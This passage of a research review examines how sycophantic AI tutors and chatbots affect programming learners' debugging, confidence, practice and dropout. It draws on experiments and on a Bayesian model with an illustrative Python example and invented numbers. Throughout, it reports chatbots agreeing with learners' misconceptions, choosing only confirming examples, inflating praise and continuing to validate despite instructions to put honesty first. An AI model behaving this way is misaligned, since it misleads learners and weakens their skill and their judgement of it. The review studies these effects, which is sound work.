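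Programmers can usually get some feedback by running their code, and Bo and colleagues' students could see their programs' scores. But they couldn't tell from a score whether the problem was the chatbot, the question or their own code. They also had several scores, and nobody had told them which one to improve.

Other users sometimes catch sycophancy. In Carro's *Flattering to Deceive* (2024), people answered factual questions with help from a GPT model built to be sycophantic. They could check its answers, and they trusted it less than another group trusted ordinary ChatGPT. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) describes Reddit users who detected sycophancy by comparing several chatbots or testing one for consistency. People who post about sycophancy are hardly typical, though, and a beginner stuck on a bug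 is less likely to run such tests. Bo and colleagues' finding is best read as applying to short sessions on a difficult task, with no warning about sycophancy.

### Would an ordinary code assistant do the same?

The high-sycophancy chatbot was an extreme case because its instructions forbade any correction. Ordinary models agree too often, but without such a rule. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) gives an idea of how much sycophantic instructions can matter. In that study, a simulated user repeatedly pushed GPT-5.4-mini towards wrong answers. With no special instructions, the model ended with the right answer on 59.6% of questions. When instructed to be strongly sycophantic, it did so on only 8.7%.

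The low-sycophancy chatbot had more help than an ordinary chatbot, which would have to find the fault itself. It didn't see the solutions, but it received notes from a model that had, and these notes could give away the answer. In the paper's sample note, the student may not appreciate the importance of fixing the imbalance in the data "with class_weight or resampling", which is the intended fix. The 44.5-point difference is therefore between a chatbot that must not correct the student and one that received notes based on the solutions. Without a third group using an ordinary chatbot, or no chatbot, we can't separate the harm done by the first from the help given by the second.

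Bo and colleagues also encouraged students to start from their own hypotheses. In pilot sessions, when people just asked what was wrong with the code, the two chatbots had little to agree with and behaved much alike. Many learners ask that kind of question, so they would meet less sycophantic agreement than these students did. The pilot sessions also suggest that asking for a diagnosis before mentioning one's own theory is an easy precaution.

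Some of the ideas the study counted as misconceptions weren't false beliefs about programming or machine learning. The list given to the first AI model included wanting to use cross-validation, which is a standard way to check a model and which the researchers call important in real work, and aiming for accuracy instead of F1, when the instructions hadn't said which to aim for. A chatbot that agreed with these ideas was unhelpful for the exercise, but it wasn't necessarily teaching anything false.

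The debugging score measures assisted performance, since students had the chatbot throughout. The second quiz comes closer to measuring learning, but it covered the same program, and students took it minutes later, having already seen the quiz statements once. They did not debug a new program alone the following week, by which time they might have forgotten the corrections or discovered their mistakes in class. A beginner writing a first loop may also respond differently from a student who has already taken a machine-learning course.

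Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment. A much larger study of decisions gives some reason to doubt that ordinary sycophancy does as much damage. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people a selection from 30 tasks, such as forecasting the stock market or dividing money, and asked which way they were leaning. Only some then chatted with an AI. The ordinary AI raised 63% more arguments for the person's leaning than against it. Yet it brought people who leaned in opposite directions 0.22 standard deviations closer together and, on tasks with a right answer, improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. A more sycophantic version brought people together less, but didn't leave them further apart than having no AI.

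These results are compatible with those of Bo and colleagues. An assistant that leans towards the user but still mentions the other side can leave people better informed, and the high-sycophancy chatbot wasn't allowed to mention the other side. If this explains both results, much of the harm in the debugging experiment came from withholding criticism. Neither study tested this directly, and Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks involved no programming.

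Naveed and Fain also ran a writing experiment that is a bit closer to coursework. In it, 198 participants drafted emails and revised them with feedback from one of four versions of the AI, ranging from objective to strongly sycophantic. The final emails, graded by another AI, didn't differ significantly in quality. Most adults can already write a complaint about a pair of headphones, so the AI may have had few misconceptions to endorse. In a separate experiment with 200 people discussing policy questions, participants rated the objective version as less respectful and less satisfying than the others. Bo and colleagues' low-sycophancy chatbot was not rated lower in this way for correcting people.

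### When users' errors spread into the advice

An AI can repeat a user's mistakes without being told to agree. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) studied this with ordinary GPT-4o and 60 adults, who had an average age of 50 and little experience with chatbots. Participants first worked alone to rank items for surviving an imaginary emergency. They then discussed their ranking with the AI and submitted a final version, which the researchers compared with an expert ranking.

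On average, a participant's first ranking included 2.2 items that weren't among the experts' top six. Each additional wrong item predicted about 0.26 more wrong items in the AI's recommendations, so participants who most needed correction tended to get the worst advice. When the AI repeated more of a participant's wrong items, both its advice and the final ranking were worse.

After two of the four tasks, everyone watched a short video about AI literacy, including sycophancy. The comparison group then watched a second video with general tips on writing prompts, while the trained group's second video taught them to leave their own assumptions out of prompts, ask for criticism and request evidence. This training made the AI much less likely to put a wrong item in the same position as the participant had, with the odds falling to about a quarter of what the comparison group's change would suggest.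 But the AI still repeated wrong items as often as before, and the final rankings didn't improve significantly. On a related measure, the AI had mirrored the trained group more closely than the comparison group from the start, so part of the fall may only be a return to normal.

The ranking study is weaker evidence about programming than the debugging experiment. People can't check a ranking by running it, as they can with code. The rankings were compared with expert judgment, which GPT-4o may not have known. If it didn't know the better answer, repeating the user's choice wasn't sycophantic in the strict sense. Koyuturk and colleagues suggest that a model may reuse items just because they are already in the conversation. They also didn't control how many mistakes people made, and people with poor rankings may have asked poorer questions. They didn't test whether anyone learned to rank better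 without the AI.

Still, the training's partial success fits what one student in Bo and colleagues' study reported from everyday use. The student had changed ChatGPT's custom instructions to put honesty ahead of validation, but found that it kept validating anyway.

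## Does flattering feedback make learners overconfident?

Feedback that repeatedly confirms a mistaken belief can make people surer of it, at least in short experiments unrelated to programming. The effect seems to come mostly from the evidence the AI leaves out, not from its compliments. Nobody seems to have tested this by giving programming students flattering feedback and comparing their predicted and actual scores. In the closest study, Python beginners who used a chatbot overestimated how much they had learned, but the chatbot had no instructions to flatter them. In three studies of subjects other than programming, people who had practised with AI didn't overestimate their unaided scores any more than people who hadn't.

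### Three true examples of a false rule

Suppose a beginner believes that `is` in Python compares values, as `==` does. In fact, `is` checks whether two names refer to the same object in memory. The beginner explains this belief to an AI tutor, asks for examples, and gets three:

```
a = 5
b = 5
a is b        # True

s = "cat"
t = "cat"
s is t        # True

p = [1, 2]
q = p
p is q        # True
```

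All three results are genuine. The first two are True because the standard version of Python keeps one copy of a small whole number or a simple string and reuses it. In the third, `q` is another name for the list `p`.

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths use Bayes' rule to work out what such examples do to a learner's confidence:

p(h | d₀, d₁) ∝ p(d₁ | h) × p(h | d₀)

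Here h is a hypothesis, d₀ is what the learner had already seen, and d₁ is the new example. The learner multiplies their confidence in each hypothesis by the probability of the new example under that hypothesis. The sign ∝ means that the learner then rescales the results to add up to 1.

Say the learner starts with a confidence of 0.5. If the belief is right, comparing equal values with `is` always gives True. If it is wrong, suppose the learner expects True only 20% of the time. After three Trues:

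confidence = (0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2³) = 0.5 / 0.504 = 0.99

That would be a sensible conclusion if the AI had picked its examples without regard to the result. But if it picked them because they return True, the learner was going to see three Trues whether or not the belief was right:

confidence = (0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.5

Examples selected to flatter a learner should leave them exactly as unsure as before. A learner who treats those examples as a fair sample can become overconfident, even if they calculate perfectly, don't mind being wrong and make no other mistake.

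Two separate lists expose the error:

```
p = [1, 2]
q = [1, 2]
p == q        # True
p is q        # False
```

Python has built two separate lists that hold the same numbers. If the belief were right, the last line could not be False, so this one case reduces the learner's confidence from 0.99 to 0. A fair sample would soon include such a case, because at the 20% rate, three fair examples would all return True less than 1% of the time. The difference also matters in real code, because appending a number to `p` changes `q` only if they are the same list.

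Being suspicious of the AI helps only partly. A learner who thinks the AI is as likely as not to pick agreeable cases should still raise their confidence from 0.5 to about 0.66 after three Trues. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion from simulated conversations in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*. Their ideal reasoner could still become dangerously confident in a false belief when the chatbot never made false claims, and when the reasoner knew the chatbot might be sycophantic. They didn't test this on people.

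### Surer, but no closer to the truth

Batista and Griffiths also prove that a group of such learners learns nothing on average from confirming examples. Suppose every learner gives a probability of 0.5 to `is` comparing values and 0.5 to it comparing identity. Half tell the AI the first hypothesis and half tell it the second. The AI then produces an example for each learner as if that learner's hypothesis were true.

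Learners who mention values always see True, which raises their confidence in that hypothesis to 0.83. Among those who mention identity, 20% see True and also go to 0.83, while 80% see False and drop to 0, so their average is 0.17. The average over everyone is (0.83 + 0.17)/2 = 0.5, which is where they started. In general:

average of p(h | d₀, d₁) = p(h | d₀)

However, an individual learner who keeps returning with the same belief grows more confident in it. In the `is` example, each further True multiplies the odds in favour of the belief by five. If the examples were chosen fairly, the learner would instead grow more confident in whichever hypothesis best predicts what Python does, which is the true one if the learner has thought of it.

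### An experiment with 2-4-6

Batista and Griffiths tested the theory on 557 adults from an online panel, using a variant of a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. Everyone saw the sequence 2-4-6, guessed the rule behind it, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely the guess was to be right. GPT-5.1 then showed them two more sequences, one at a time, and they guessed and rated again after each. The rule was that all three numbers had to be even.

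The AI's method of choosing sequences was assigned at random, and all the sequences were meant to obey the true rule. For someone who had guessed "goes up by 2", a confirming sequence might be 8-10-12 and a disconfirming one 2-8-14.

| How the AI chose its sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| To confirm the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| Default GPT-5.1, with no instructions on choosing | 5.9% | +5.4 points |
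| To disconfirm the person's guess | 14.1% | -20.6 points |
| From a prepared list of random even numbers | 29.5% | -56.8 points |

About one in 17 people who used the default chatbot found the rule, yet the group's confidence rose. People who saw unselected sequences found it five times as often. Most of them also failed, but their confidence fell so much that they were much less likely to end up sure of a wrong answer.

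A fifth version of the AI had instructions to validate people's thinking enthusiastically and make them feel intelligent, but none about which sequences to choose. In that group, 11.8% found the rule. Agreeableness alone therefore didn't make discovery rarer than it was with the default chatbot. The rate was higher, but with only about 100 people in each group, the difference may well be chance.

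The results support the claim about confidence better than the claim about discovery. People who saw disconfirming sequences ended up far less sure than those who saw confirming ones, but they weren't significantly more likely to find the rule. Perhaps a sequence that refutes one guess can still fit similar guesses. For example, 2-8-14 rules out "goes up by 2" but not "goes up in equal steps". Batista and Griffiths also call the default and confirming versions statistically equivalent, but for discovery they set the limit for equivalence at 11.9 percentage points, which is more than either group's success rate.

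Dropout was also uneven, with 16.1% of the random group leaving without giving a final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of the confirming group. If the people who left were stuck, the random group's success rate is too high. But counting 16% of that group as extra failures would still leave the rate at about 25%, so dropout can't explain most of the gap.

The default chatbot's fault was closest to withholding criticism, because its sequences could all be valid and still leave out the ones that would have refuted the guess. A learner with a code editor is better off than these participants, who couldn't try sequences of their own. The guess "goes up by 2, all even" is narrower than the true rule, so every sequence that fits it also fits the rule and can't refute it. But the belief that `is` returns True for any equal values is too broad, so a learner who keeps comparing equal values will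 eventually try two lists and see False, unless they only try small numbers.

Bo and colleagues' debugging experiment, however, didn't show the predicted rise in certainty about wrong beliefs.

### Does agreement make people think they are cleverer?

A learner could also become overconfident about their ability in general. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, had 3,285 people hold short conversations with chatbots across three experiments. The sycophantic chatbots made people more inclined to think themselves better than average on traits such as intelligence and empathy, even though the conversations were about politics.

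*Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes three experiments. In the first, 1,083 Americans discussed gun control with GPT-4o, which was told to validate their views, told to challenge them, or given no instructions. A comparison group chatted with it about cats and dogs. The second experiment repeated this with GPT-5 and three other political issues. The third used GPT-5, Claude and Gemini, and split the validating and challenging chatbots into versions that presented facts and versions that didn't.

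Validation mostly affected how much people enjoyed the conversation, and its effects on their opinions were small. *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that the validating chatbot raised certainty by 4.04 percentage points and made attitudes 2.68 points more extreme, while the chatbot without instructions didn't make attitudes significantly more extreme. In the third experiment, the validating chatbot left people with more extreme views than the challenging one only when the chatbots presented facts.

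This fits Batista and Griffiths's theory, since one-sided facts are a selected sample, and Cheng and colleagues' finding that a warm style did not significantly change how right people thought they were. The three studies concern number rules, politics and personal disputes, so they apply to programming only by analogy. But they suggest that praise such as "Great question!" harms a learner's calibration less than examples chosen to confirm the learner's guess.

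The self-ratings are harder to interpret. The participants didn't take an intelligence test, so some may have underrated themselves at first and ended up with more accurate ratings. Rathje and colleagues also measured these effects right after a brief chat, and the effects may not last. A beginner who is told "you think like a real engineer" may feel cleverer that evening, but less so when their code fails a test the next morning.

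### Do people who use AI overestimate themselves?

The best evidence from programming comes from *AI Meets the Classroom* (Lehmann, Cornelius and Sting, 2024). In two laboratory experiments, 176 students, nearly all new to Python or beginners, worked through a 45-minute introduction to the language. About half, chosen at random, had access to a now-outdated version of ChatGPT during the lesson. Everyone then took a test without it and rated how much they had learned on a five-point scale.

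Students with the chatbot rated their progress 0.34 points higher than students without it whose scores had improved by the same amount. In the same analysis, each extra correct answer went with a rating about 0.15 points higher. The chatbot therefore raised students' sense of progress about as much as two more correct answers out of 20 would have. The analysis was exploratory, and the result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.044). The students also didn't predict their scores, so it's unknown whether they expected to do better than they did.

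Other work on programmers reports overconfidence but can't show that AI caused it, because beginners also misjudge themselves without AI and the studies lack a comparison group that worked without it. *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists* (2025) describes earlier research in which novices using AI greatly overestimated both their programming ability and their understanding of the generated code. In *The Widening Gap* (2024), 20 of 21 students finished a program with help from the code assistant Copilot, but ten of the 21 had trouble monitoring or directing their own thinking.

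Studies of other subjects have compared learners with and without AI, and their results are mostly reassuring. Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Against Deskilling*, had 704 people practise fractions, most of them with an AI assistant, and then take a test without it. Every group underestimated its score, with no significant difference between them. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had 211 undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic such as gene editing. Students with and without AI predicted almost the same scores, 37% and 38%, when the actual average was 51%. However, the students without AI overestimated how much it would have helped them.

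In the undergraduate statistics course described in *Beyond Access* (2026), students who had practised with an unrestricted chatbot rated themselves about 8 points below their unaided final exam score on average, while students without one rated themselves about 8 points above theirs. The evidence for that difference was borderline, and two of the three earlier topics showed no significant difference. On the other topic, chatbot users rated themselves 14 points below their score and the other students rated themselves 17 points above. Perhaps students who rely on a chatbot notice how much of the work it does.

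AI users may still misjudge their own skill. Maier and colleagues cite a trial by Bastani and colleagues in which high-school students practised maths with unrestricted ChatGPT, then did worse than others in an unaided exam without realising it. If AI lowers a learner's skill but doesn't change their confidence, the learner becomes overconfident.

### Judging a score that the AI helped to earn

Results also depend on whether people judge their assisted performance or their unaided skill. *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024) gave people 20 logic problems from a law-school entrance test. Participants in the AI groups used ChatGPT on every problem and then estimated how many they had got right.

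In the first experiment, 246 people with AI overestimated their score by about four points, which seemed worse than in an older study of people without AI. The second experiment included its own group without AI and offered everyone a bonus for accurate estimates. People with AI thought they had 17.1 answers right but had 13.3, while those without it thought they had 13.6 but had 9.7, so both groups overestimated by almost the same amount. This comparison doesn't support Aalto University's headline, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*.

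People using AI were more confident in their answers, even the wrong ones. Their confidence in wrong answers averaged 83 out of 100, compared with 73 for people without AI. But accuracy rose more than confidence did, from 49% without AI to 67% with it. People with more technical knowledge of AI tended to judge their own scores slightly less accurately, which is a little worrying for programmers. The experiment didn't test how well people could do afterwards without AI, or how well they thought they could do.

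### Flattery or finished work?

A learner can become overconfident without any flattery. Suppose a beginner finishes five exercises with a code assistant that writes the hard parts and gives no praise. All five programs pass their tests, and the beginner concludes that loops are no longer a problem. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) suggests a model of how this happens, in which AI improves a person's work faster than their understanding, and the person judges their ability by the work.

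The results from Lehmann and colleagues only partly fit that explanation. Controlling for how many practice exercises each student had solved barely changed the chatbot's effect on perceived learning, so the number of exercises doesn't explain why students felt they had learned more. The work may have felt smoother, or they may have mistaken following an explanation for being able to write the code.

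Koch describes experiments that support the second possibility. In one by Steyvers and colleagues, longer explanations made people more confident in an AI's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In another, by Li and colleagues, people's confidence in their own judgments moved towards the confidence an AI expressed, and the change lasted after the AI was gone. An AI can therefore raise learners' confidence by expressing high confidence itself, even if it doesn't flatter them.

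The remedy for overconfidence depends on its source. More accurate feedback should help a learner who believes a false rule because the AI kept agreeing with it. It may do little for a learner whose programs work but who couldn't have written them alone. That learner needs to try a similar exercise without help.

A trial could separate the effects of flattery and complete code by assigning beginners to four groups, each given either hints or complete code and either accurate or inflated comments. Everyone would then predict their score on a new exercise and attempt it without the AI. If inflated comments widened the gap between predicted and actual scores even among learners who got only hints, flattery would be the cause. If complete code widened it even with accurate comments, the code would be the likely cause. Both together might also widen the gap more than either alone, for example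 when an AI writes most of `largest` and then tells the learner, "You've mastered loops!"

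## Does inflated feedback reduce practice, or keep beginners going?

Inflated feedback could reduce practice or keep beginners going, depending on the learner. People tend to stop practising once they think they know enough, so feedback that overstates their skill should make them stop too early. But a beginner who thinks they will never learn to program may give up, and inflated feedback might prevent that. No study seems to have measured how long people practise programming while varying only how inflated an AI's feedback is. The best experiments on when learners stop used word lists and definitions, so they apply to code only by analogy. The evidence on dropout comes from programming, but little of it involves inflated feedback.

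### How do learners decide that they have practised enough?

Suppose a learner has finished three exercises on loops and is deciding whether to do a fourth. According to discrepancy-reduction theory, which *Improving self-monitoring and self-regulation* (2012) summarises, the learner compares how well they understand loops with how well they want to understand them. If they notice a gap, they practise more and check again. They stop when they no longer see a gap, even if one remains.

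In *Self-Regulated Learning*, Bjork, Dunlosky and Kornell (2013) report that students often work this way, studying one chapter until they expect to remember it and then turning to the next. In laboratory experiments, students tend to drop material when another attempt would still help. Karpicke (2009) let students choose whether to test themselves on an item, study it or remove it. Many removed items instead of continuing to test themselves, and later remembered those items poorly. Karpicke's explanation is that students who can recall something tend to believe they have learned it. A beginner whose `largest` passes its tests could make the same mistake even without flattery.

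Students don't always stop practicing after one correct answer. In one survey that Bjork and colleagues describe, students said they kept using a flashcard until they had recalled the answer at least three times. Learners may also stop when they feel they are no longer making progress, whatever level they have reached.

### Do false beliefs change what people practise?

People who feel unsure of something usually do know it less well, so it's hard to tell whether the feeling or the lack of knowledge makes them practise. Metcalfe and Finn (2008), in *Evidence that judgments of learning are causally related to study choice*, separated the two. Participants learned pairs of words in two rounds. Some pairs appeared three times in the first round and once in the second, while others appeared once and then three times. By the end, they remembered both sets equally well, but they felt surer of the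 pairs they had seen more often in the first round and mostly chose to restudy the others.

When participants in a second experiment made their judgements after a delay, the false impression disappeared, and so did the bias in what they restudied. A third experiment used some pairs that were much harder to recall than they looked. Participants rated these as highly as easier pairs, and their study choices again followed the mistaken ratings.

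The volume of a spoken word can mislead people in a similar way. *Limited cue integration in metacognitive control decisions* (Schulz, Bröder and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which people heard words at different volumes. They expected to remember the loud words better and more often chose to restudy the quiet ones, but volume made no difference to what they recalled. Inflated feedback should work much like this, since it raises a learner's confidence without raising their skill.

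However, what people believe they have learned is only loosely related to what they choose to practice. In their second experiment, Schulz and colleagues showed people 60 words that varied in font and in how common they were. Half the participants predicted which words they would remember, and the other half chose which to restudy. A word's font and how common it was affected predictions more than choices. Some people tended to restudy the kinds of words that others expected to remember. Schulz and colleagues suggest that effort also matters, because someone may rate 40 of the 60 words as poorly learned and still not want to restudy all 40.

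Rewards can also outweigh difficulty when people decide what to study. In a programming course, deadlines and marks probably largely determine how many exercises a student does. Inflated feedback can reduce practice more when the exercises are optional or when someone is learning alone.

Asking learners to judge their own learning may change how much they study. In *Making Judgments of Learning Increases Restudy Choices*, people who rated how well they had learned each word pair chose to restudy more pairs. In the first experiment, the ratings also made their memory worse, so they may have restudied more because they had learned less. Researchers who ask beginners to rate their confidence after every exercise could therefore alter the practice they are trying to measure.

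### Does overconfidence reduce learning?

Dunlosky and Rawson (2012) tested this with undergraduates learning definitions of key terms. The students wrote each definition from memory and judged whether they had it right. They kept practising a definition until they had judged it correct three times, so a student who marked generously could finish without ever getting it right. Before judging, half the students compared their answer with a list of the ideas it should contain. The other half were more overconfident and remembered less on a test two days later.

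*Improving self-monitoring and self-regulation* gives less support than it seems to for the view that inflation ends practice early. Its second experiment indicated that the less overconfident students did better mainly because they processed the material more thoroughly, not because they studied for longer. A student who thinks an answer is right has little reason to look for what is missing. Beginners who get inflated feedback might likewise submit as many programs as anyone else but learn less from each.

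The second experiment compared students who already differed in how accurately they judged themselves, and careful students may be both more accurate and better at learning. The students' overconfidence also came from their own marking, not from a teacher or an AI.

In an earlier study by Thiede and colleagues, described in the same article, students read several texts, and some wrote down keywords for each one after a delay. These students judged their understanding more accurately, chose to reread the texts they had understood least, and did better on the final test. Choosing what to reread is a little like choosing which programming topic to practise, but writing keywords may have helped some students in ways other than improving their judgement.

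### A learner with invented numbers

A simple model can show how inflated feedback might either shorten practice or prevent dropout. All the numbers in it are invented. Let a learner's true success be their chance of solving a new loop exercise without help. After n practice exercises, it is:

true success = 1 - 0.6 × 0.8^n

The learner starts with a 0.40 chance of success, and each exercise removes a fifth of the remaining chance of failure. The chance of success is 0.52 after one exercise, 0.75 after four, 0.899 after eight and 0.92 after nine. The learner stops once their perceived chance of success reaches 0.9.

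With accurate feedback, perceived success equals true success, so the learner does nine exercises, though eight would fall less than a thousandth short of the stopping point. If inflated feedback adds 0.15 to the learner's estimate, the learner stops after four exercises, believing their success is 0.90 when it is really 0.75.

Inflation can increase practice in this model if learners also quit when their perceived success is below 0.5. Suppose they get some feedback on a warm-up task before the first exercise. A beginner given accurate feedback sees 0.40 and quits at once, while one given inflated feedback sees 0.55, carries on, and reaches 0.75. The 0.15 inflation therefore raises practice from no exercises to four, whereas without the quitting rule it cut practice from nine to four.

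The table shows how the result depends on the assumptions. Each cell gives the number of exercises and the final true success.

| Assumptions | Accurate feedback | Inflated feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Learner stops at a perceived 0.9 and never quits | 9 exercises, 0.92 | 4 exercises, 0.75 |
| Learner also quits below a perceived 0.5 | 0 exercises, 0.40 | 4 exercises, 0.75 |
| Learner quits below 0.5, but only the warm-up feedback is inflated | 0 exercises, 0.40 | 9 exercises, 0.92 |
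| Learner never quits, but learns half as much from each exercise with inflated feedback | 9 exercises, 0.92 | 9 exercises, 0.77 |
| Learner never quits, and stops when an exercise adds less than 0.03 to perceived success | 8 exercises, 0.90 | 8 exercises, 0.90 |

In the third row, the learner needs inflated feedback only once. After one exercise their true success is 0.52, which is above the quitting point, so accurate feedback no longer makes them quit. If real beginners are like this, the case for inflated feedback applies only to the first few exercises.

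The fourth row shows why counting exercises can mislead. If inflated feedback leaves out faults, each exercise might remove only a tenth of the remaining failures. The flattered learner then does nine exercises before feeling ready, the same number as the accurately informed learner, but ends up well behind. This would fit what Dunlosky and Rawson found.

In the last row, inflation makes no difference, because adding 0.15 to every estimate doesn't change the progress the learner sees from one exercise to the next. But if an AI called every program perfect from the start, the learner would see no progress and might stop almost immediately.

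The model also gives a break-even point for a whole class. Suppose every student starts at 0.40, and a share q of them would quit below 0.5 while the others never quit. Average final success is 0.919 - 0.519q with accurate feedback and 0.754 with inflated feedback, regardless of q. Inflated feedback therefore gives a higher average if q is more than about 32%. Inflating only the warm-up feedback gives a higher average than either, since everyone then reaches 0.92.

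Real beginners can also run their code and see whether it works. A learner who believes their chance of success is 0.90 and then fails two exercises in a row may lower that estimate, whatever the AI told them. The model leaves this out, so it probably overstates how long a fixed amount of inflation would last.

### Why do students leave a first programming course?

Many students fail or drop out. Watson and Li (2014), in *Failure Rates in Introductory Programming Revisited*, found an average pass rate of 67.7% across 161 courses. The 32% who didn't pass match the model's break-even point only by coincidence, because students fail for many reasons, and many of them never decided that they were hopeless.

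Kinnunen and Malmi (2006) studied a first course at Helsinki University of Technology in which 30% to 50% of students dropped out each year. They interviewed 18 students and then sent a questionnaire to those who had left. In *Why Students Drop Out CS1 Course?*, they report that the most common reasons were lack of time and lack of motivation, both of which depended partly on how difficult the course seemed. Encouragement might help students who find the course too hard, but it can't do much for those who lack time.

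Confidence seems to matter to those who stay. Psychologists use the term self-efficacy for a person's belief that they can succeed at a particular kind of task. Lishinski, Yadav and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Program*, found that self-efficacy and performance in a first programming course affected each other. Students with higher self-efficacy tended to do better, and their results then changed their self-efficacy. Some students were therefore confident because they were already doing well, which makes it hard to say how much a boost in confidence alone would help.

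Some beginners think they are doing badly when they aren't. In *Why do CS1 Students Think They're Bad at Programming?*, Gorson and O'Rourke (2020) surveyed 214 students at three universities. Many took ordinary parts of programming, such as getting an error message or looking up syntax, as signs of low ability. Students who more often judged themselves this way had lower self-efficacy.

Such students don't need inflated feedback. In the model, a beginner whose true success is 0.55 but who believes it is 0.45 would quit, and accurate feedback would keep them going. A tutor could truthfully tell them that experienced programmers look up syntax all the time. Inflation has an advantage over accurate feedback only for beginners who are doing badly, know it, and would quit because of it. Nobody seems to have established how many dropouts fit that description.

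### Does encouragement make beginners practise more?

The closest experiment is probably in Lee and Ko's (2011) *Personifying Programming Tool Feedback Improves Novice Programmers' Learning*. They recruited 116 beginners online to play Gidget, a game about fixing a robot's faulty code, and let them quit whenever they liked. For one group, the robot had a friendly face and blamed itself for mistakes, while the other group got terse, conventional messages.

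Players with the friendly robot completed significantly more levels. They also played longer on average, 50 minutes against 39, but playing times varied so widely that this difference could be chance. The friendly robot still reported its errors, so the experiment supports using a kinder tone but doesn't show that inflated feedback helps.

In *Adaptive Immediate Feedback Can Improve Novice Programming Engagement and Intention to Persist in Computer Science*, Marwan, Gao and colleagues (2020) tried praise that depended on the student's code. High-school beginners used software that told them, as they worked, which parts of a program they had got right and which they hadn't. They spent less time idle than a group without this feedback, and said they were more likely to continue with computer science. There was some evidence that they also did better on a later task without the feedback.

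This was a small pilot, and the feedback gave students useful information as well as encouragement, so either could explain the results. Still, beginners in both experiments showed some sign of greater persistence without being told that broken code worked.

### Do learners believe encouragement from an AI?

Vu, Shi and Hsu (2026), in *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?*, studied how students respond to the same tutor under different labels. Their 27 participants, aged 18 or 19, were taking introductory computer science courses. Each had two text-chat sessions on explaining Python code, one with a "human tutor" and one with an "AI tutor", but the same researcher wrote the replies in both. After the tenth student, Vu and colleagues stopped telling the researcher which label each student saw.

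Students felt equally competent with both tutors, with a median score of 10 out of 12. They rated their relationship with the supposed human higher, at 19 out of 24 compared with 16, but no difference was statistically significant after correction for the four comparisons.

In interviews, 11 students doubted that an AI could offer real care or connection, and four found the human more motivating. But the AI's encouragement did motivate some students. One said "nice thinking" gave them "more motivation to keep going", and another said the AI's compliments made success seem possible even though they had started with low confidence.

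Five students felt more pressure or anxiety with the human tutor, though some saw this as a reason to try harder. One thought they could make any number of mistakes in front of an AI without being judged.

Three students found it discouraging when a tutor offered to reveal the answer near the end of a session. One took the offer to mean that they weren't close and "should just give up, essentially". Help can therefore sound like a low opinion of the learner even when the tutor only means to save time. (When an assistant simply writes the code, the learner may also lose the practice itself.)

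These results concern deserved encouragement, such as the tutor's scripted "Nice work, you did that without help!" for students who had solved a problem on the first try. Sessions were designed to last about half an hour, so the study couldn't measure who would have kept going. Vu and colleagues also didn't check whether students believed the labels, and several thought the supposedly human tutor sounded like an AI.

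An AI's praise would presumably neither help nor harm learners who stop believing it. Vu and colleagues describe a study by Lipnevich and Smith in which some students who thought their essay feedback came from a computer discounted its praise because they assumed it praised everyone. Sycophantic agreement might affect learners for longer, since a learner who ignores compliments may still accept an explanation of how Python works.

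### Which position has better support?

The experimental evidence is stronger for the view that inflated feedback ends practice early, but it comes from studies of memorising. These studies show that false confidence can change what people choose to study, and that overconfident students remember less. They don't show that a "9/10" from a chatbot makes a beginner skip the next exercise, and it may not if the exercises are compulsory.

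The view that encouragement prevents dropout draws on research with programmers, but nearly all of that research supports a kind tone, accurate praise or correcting students who underrate themselves, rather than inflated feedback. Lenient passes did keep some weaker students in school, but they did so by giving course credit. Inflated praise may also lead unconfident learners to avoid hard exercises, as it did with some children in the Dutch museum study. These learners might keep practising for weeks but choose only problems they can already solve.

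The effects of a little early flattery may be fairly easy to undo. *Improving self-monitoring and self-regulation* reports that, as in Kulhavy and Stock's research, the schoolchildren in experiments by Metcalfe and Finn (2012) were especially likely to correct a wrong answer if they had been very sure of it. A beginner who gets inflated feedback in the first week and accurate feedback afterwards may therefore recover. The danger is greater if the inflation continues, because the learner then has less reason to check their work.

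Which kind of feedback looks better depends on whether researchers count the students who quit. Using the model's numbers, suppose half of a class would quit under accurate feedback. Those who finish would have an average success of 0.92, compared with 0.75 for the class given inflated feedback, so a test given only to finishers would make accurate feedback look much better. When everyone who started is counted, inflated feedback does better, with an average of 0.75 compared with 0.66. A trial of AI feedback would therefore have to find the students who left and test them too.

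## What do trials of code assistants show, and how much is due to inflated feedback?

People who learn something new with a code assistant sometimes end up with less unaided skill than people who work alone. In the clearest trial with programmers, those with an assistant scored about 50% on a later quiz, compared with about 67% for those without one. Other trials have found no loss, or a gain. None of these trials varied how flattering the AI was, so they are only indirect evidence about inflated feedback. Inflation probably explains little of the losses, because the learners mostly asked for answers and explanations and seldom asked the AI to judge their work.

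### Learning a new library with an assistant

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to learn Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. All of them used Python at least once a week and had tried AI coding tools, but none had used Trio. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks: writing a timer that prints every second while other functions run, and fetching records when some might be missing. Everyone had instructions and web search. Half, chosen at random, also had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o that could write complete solutions to both tasks on request.

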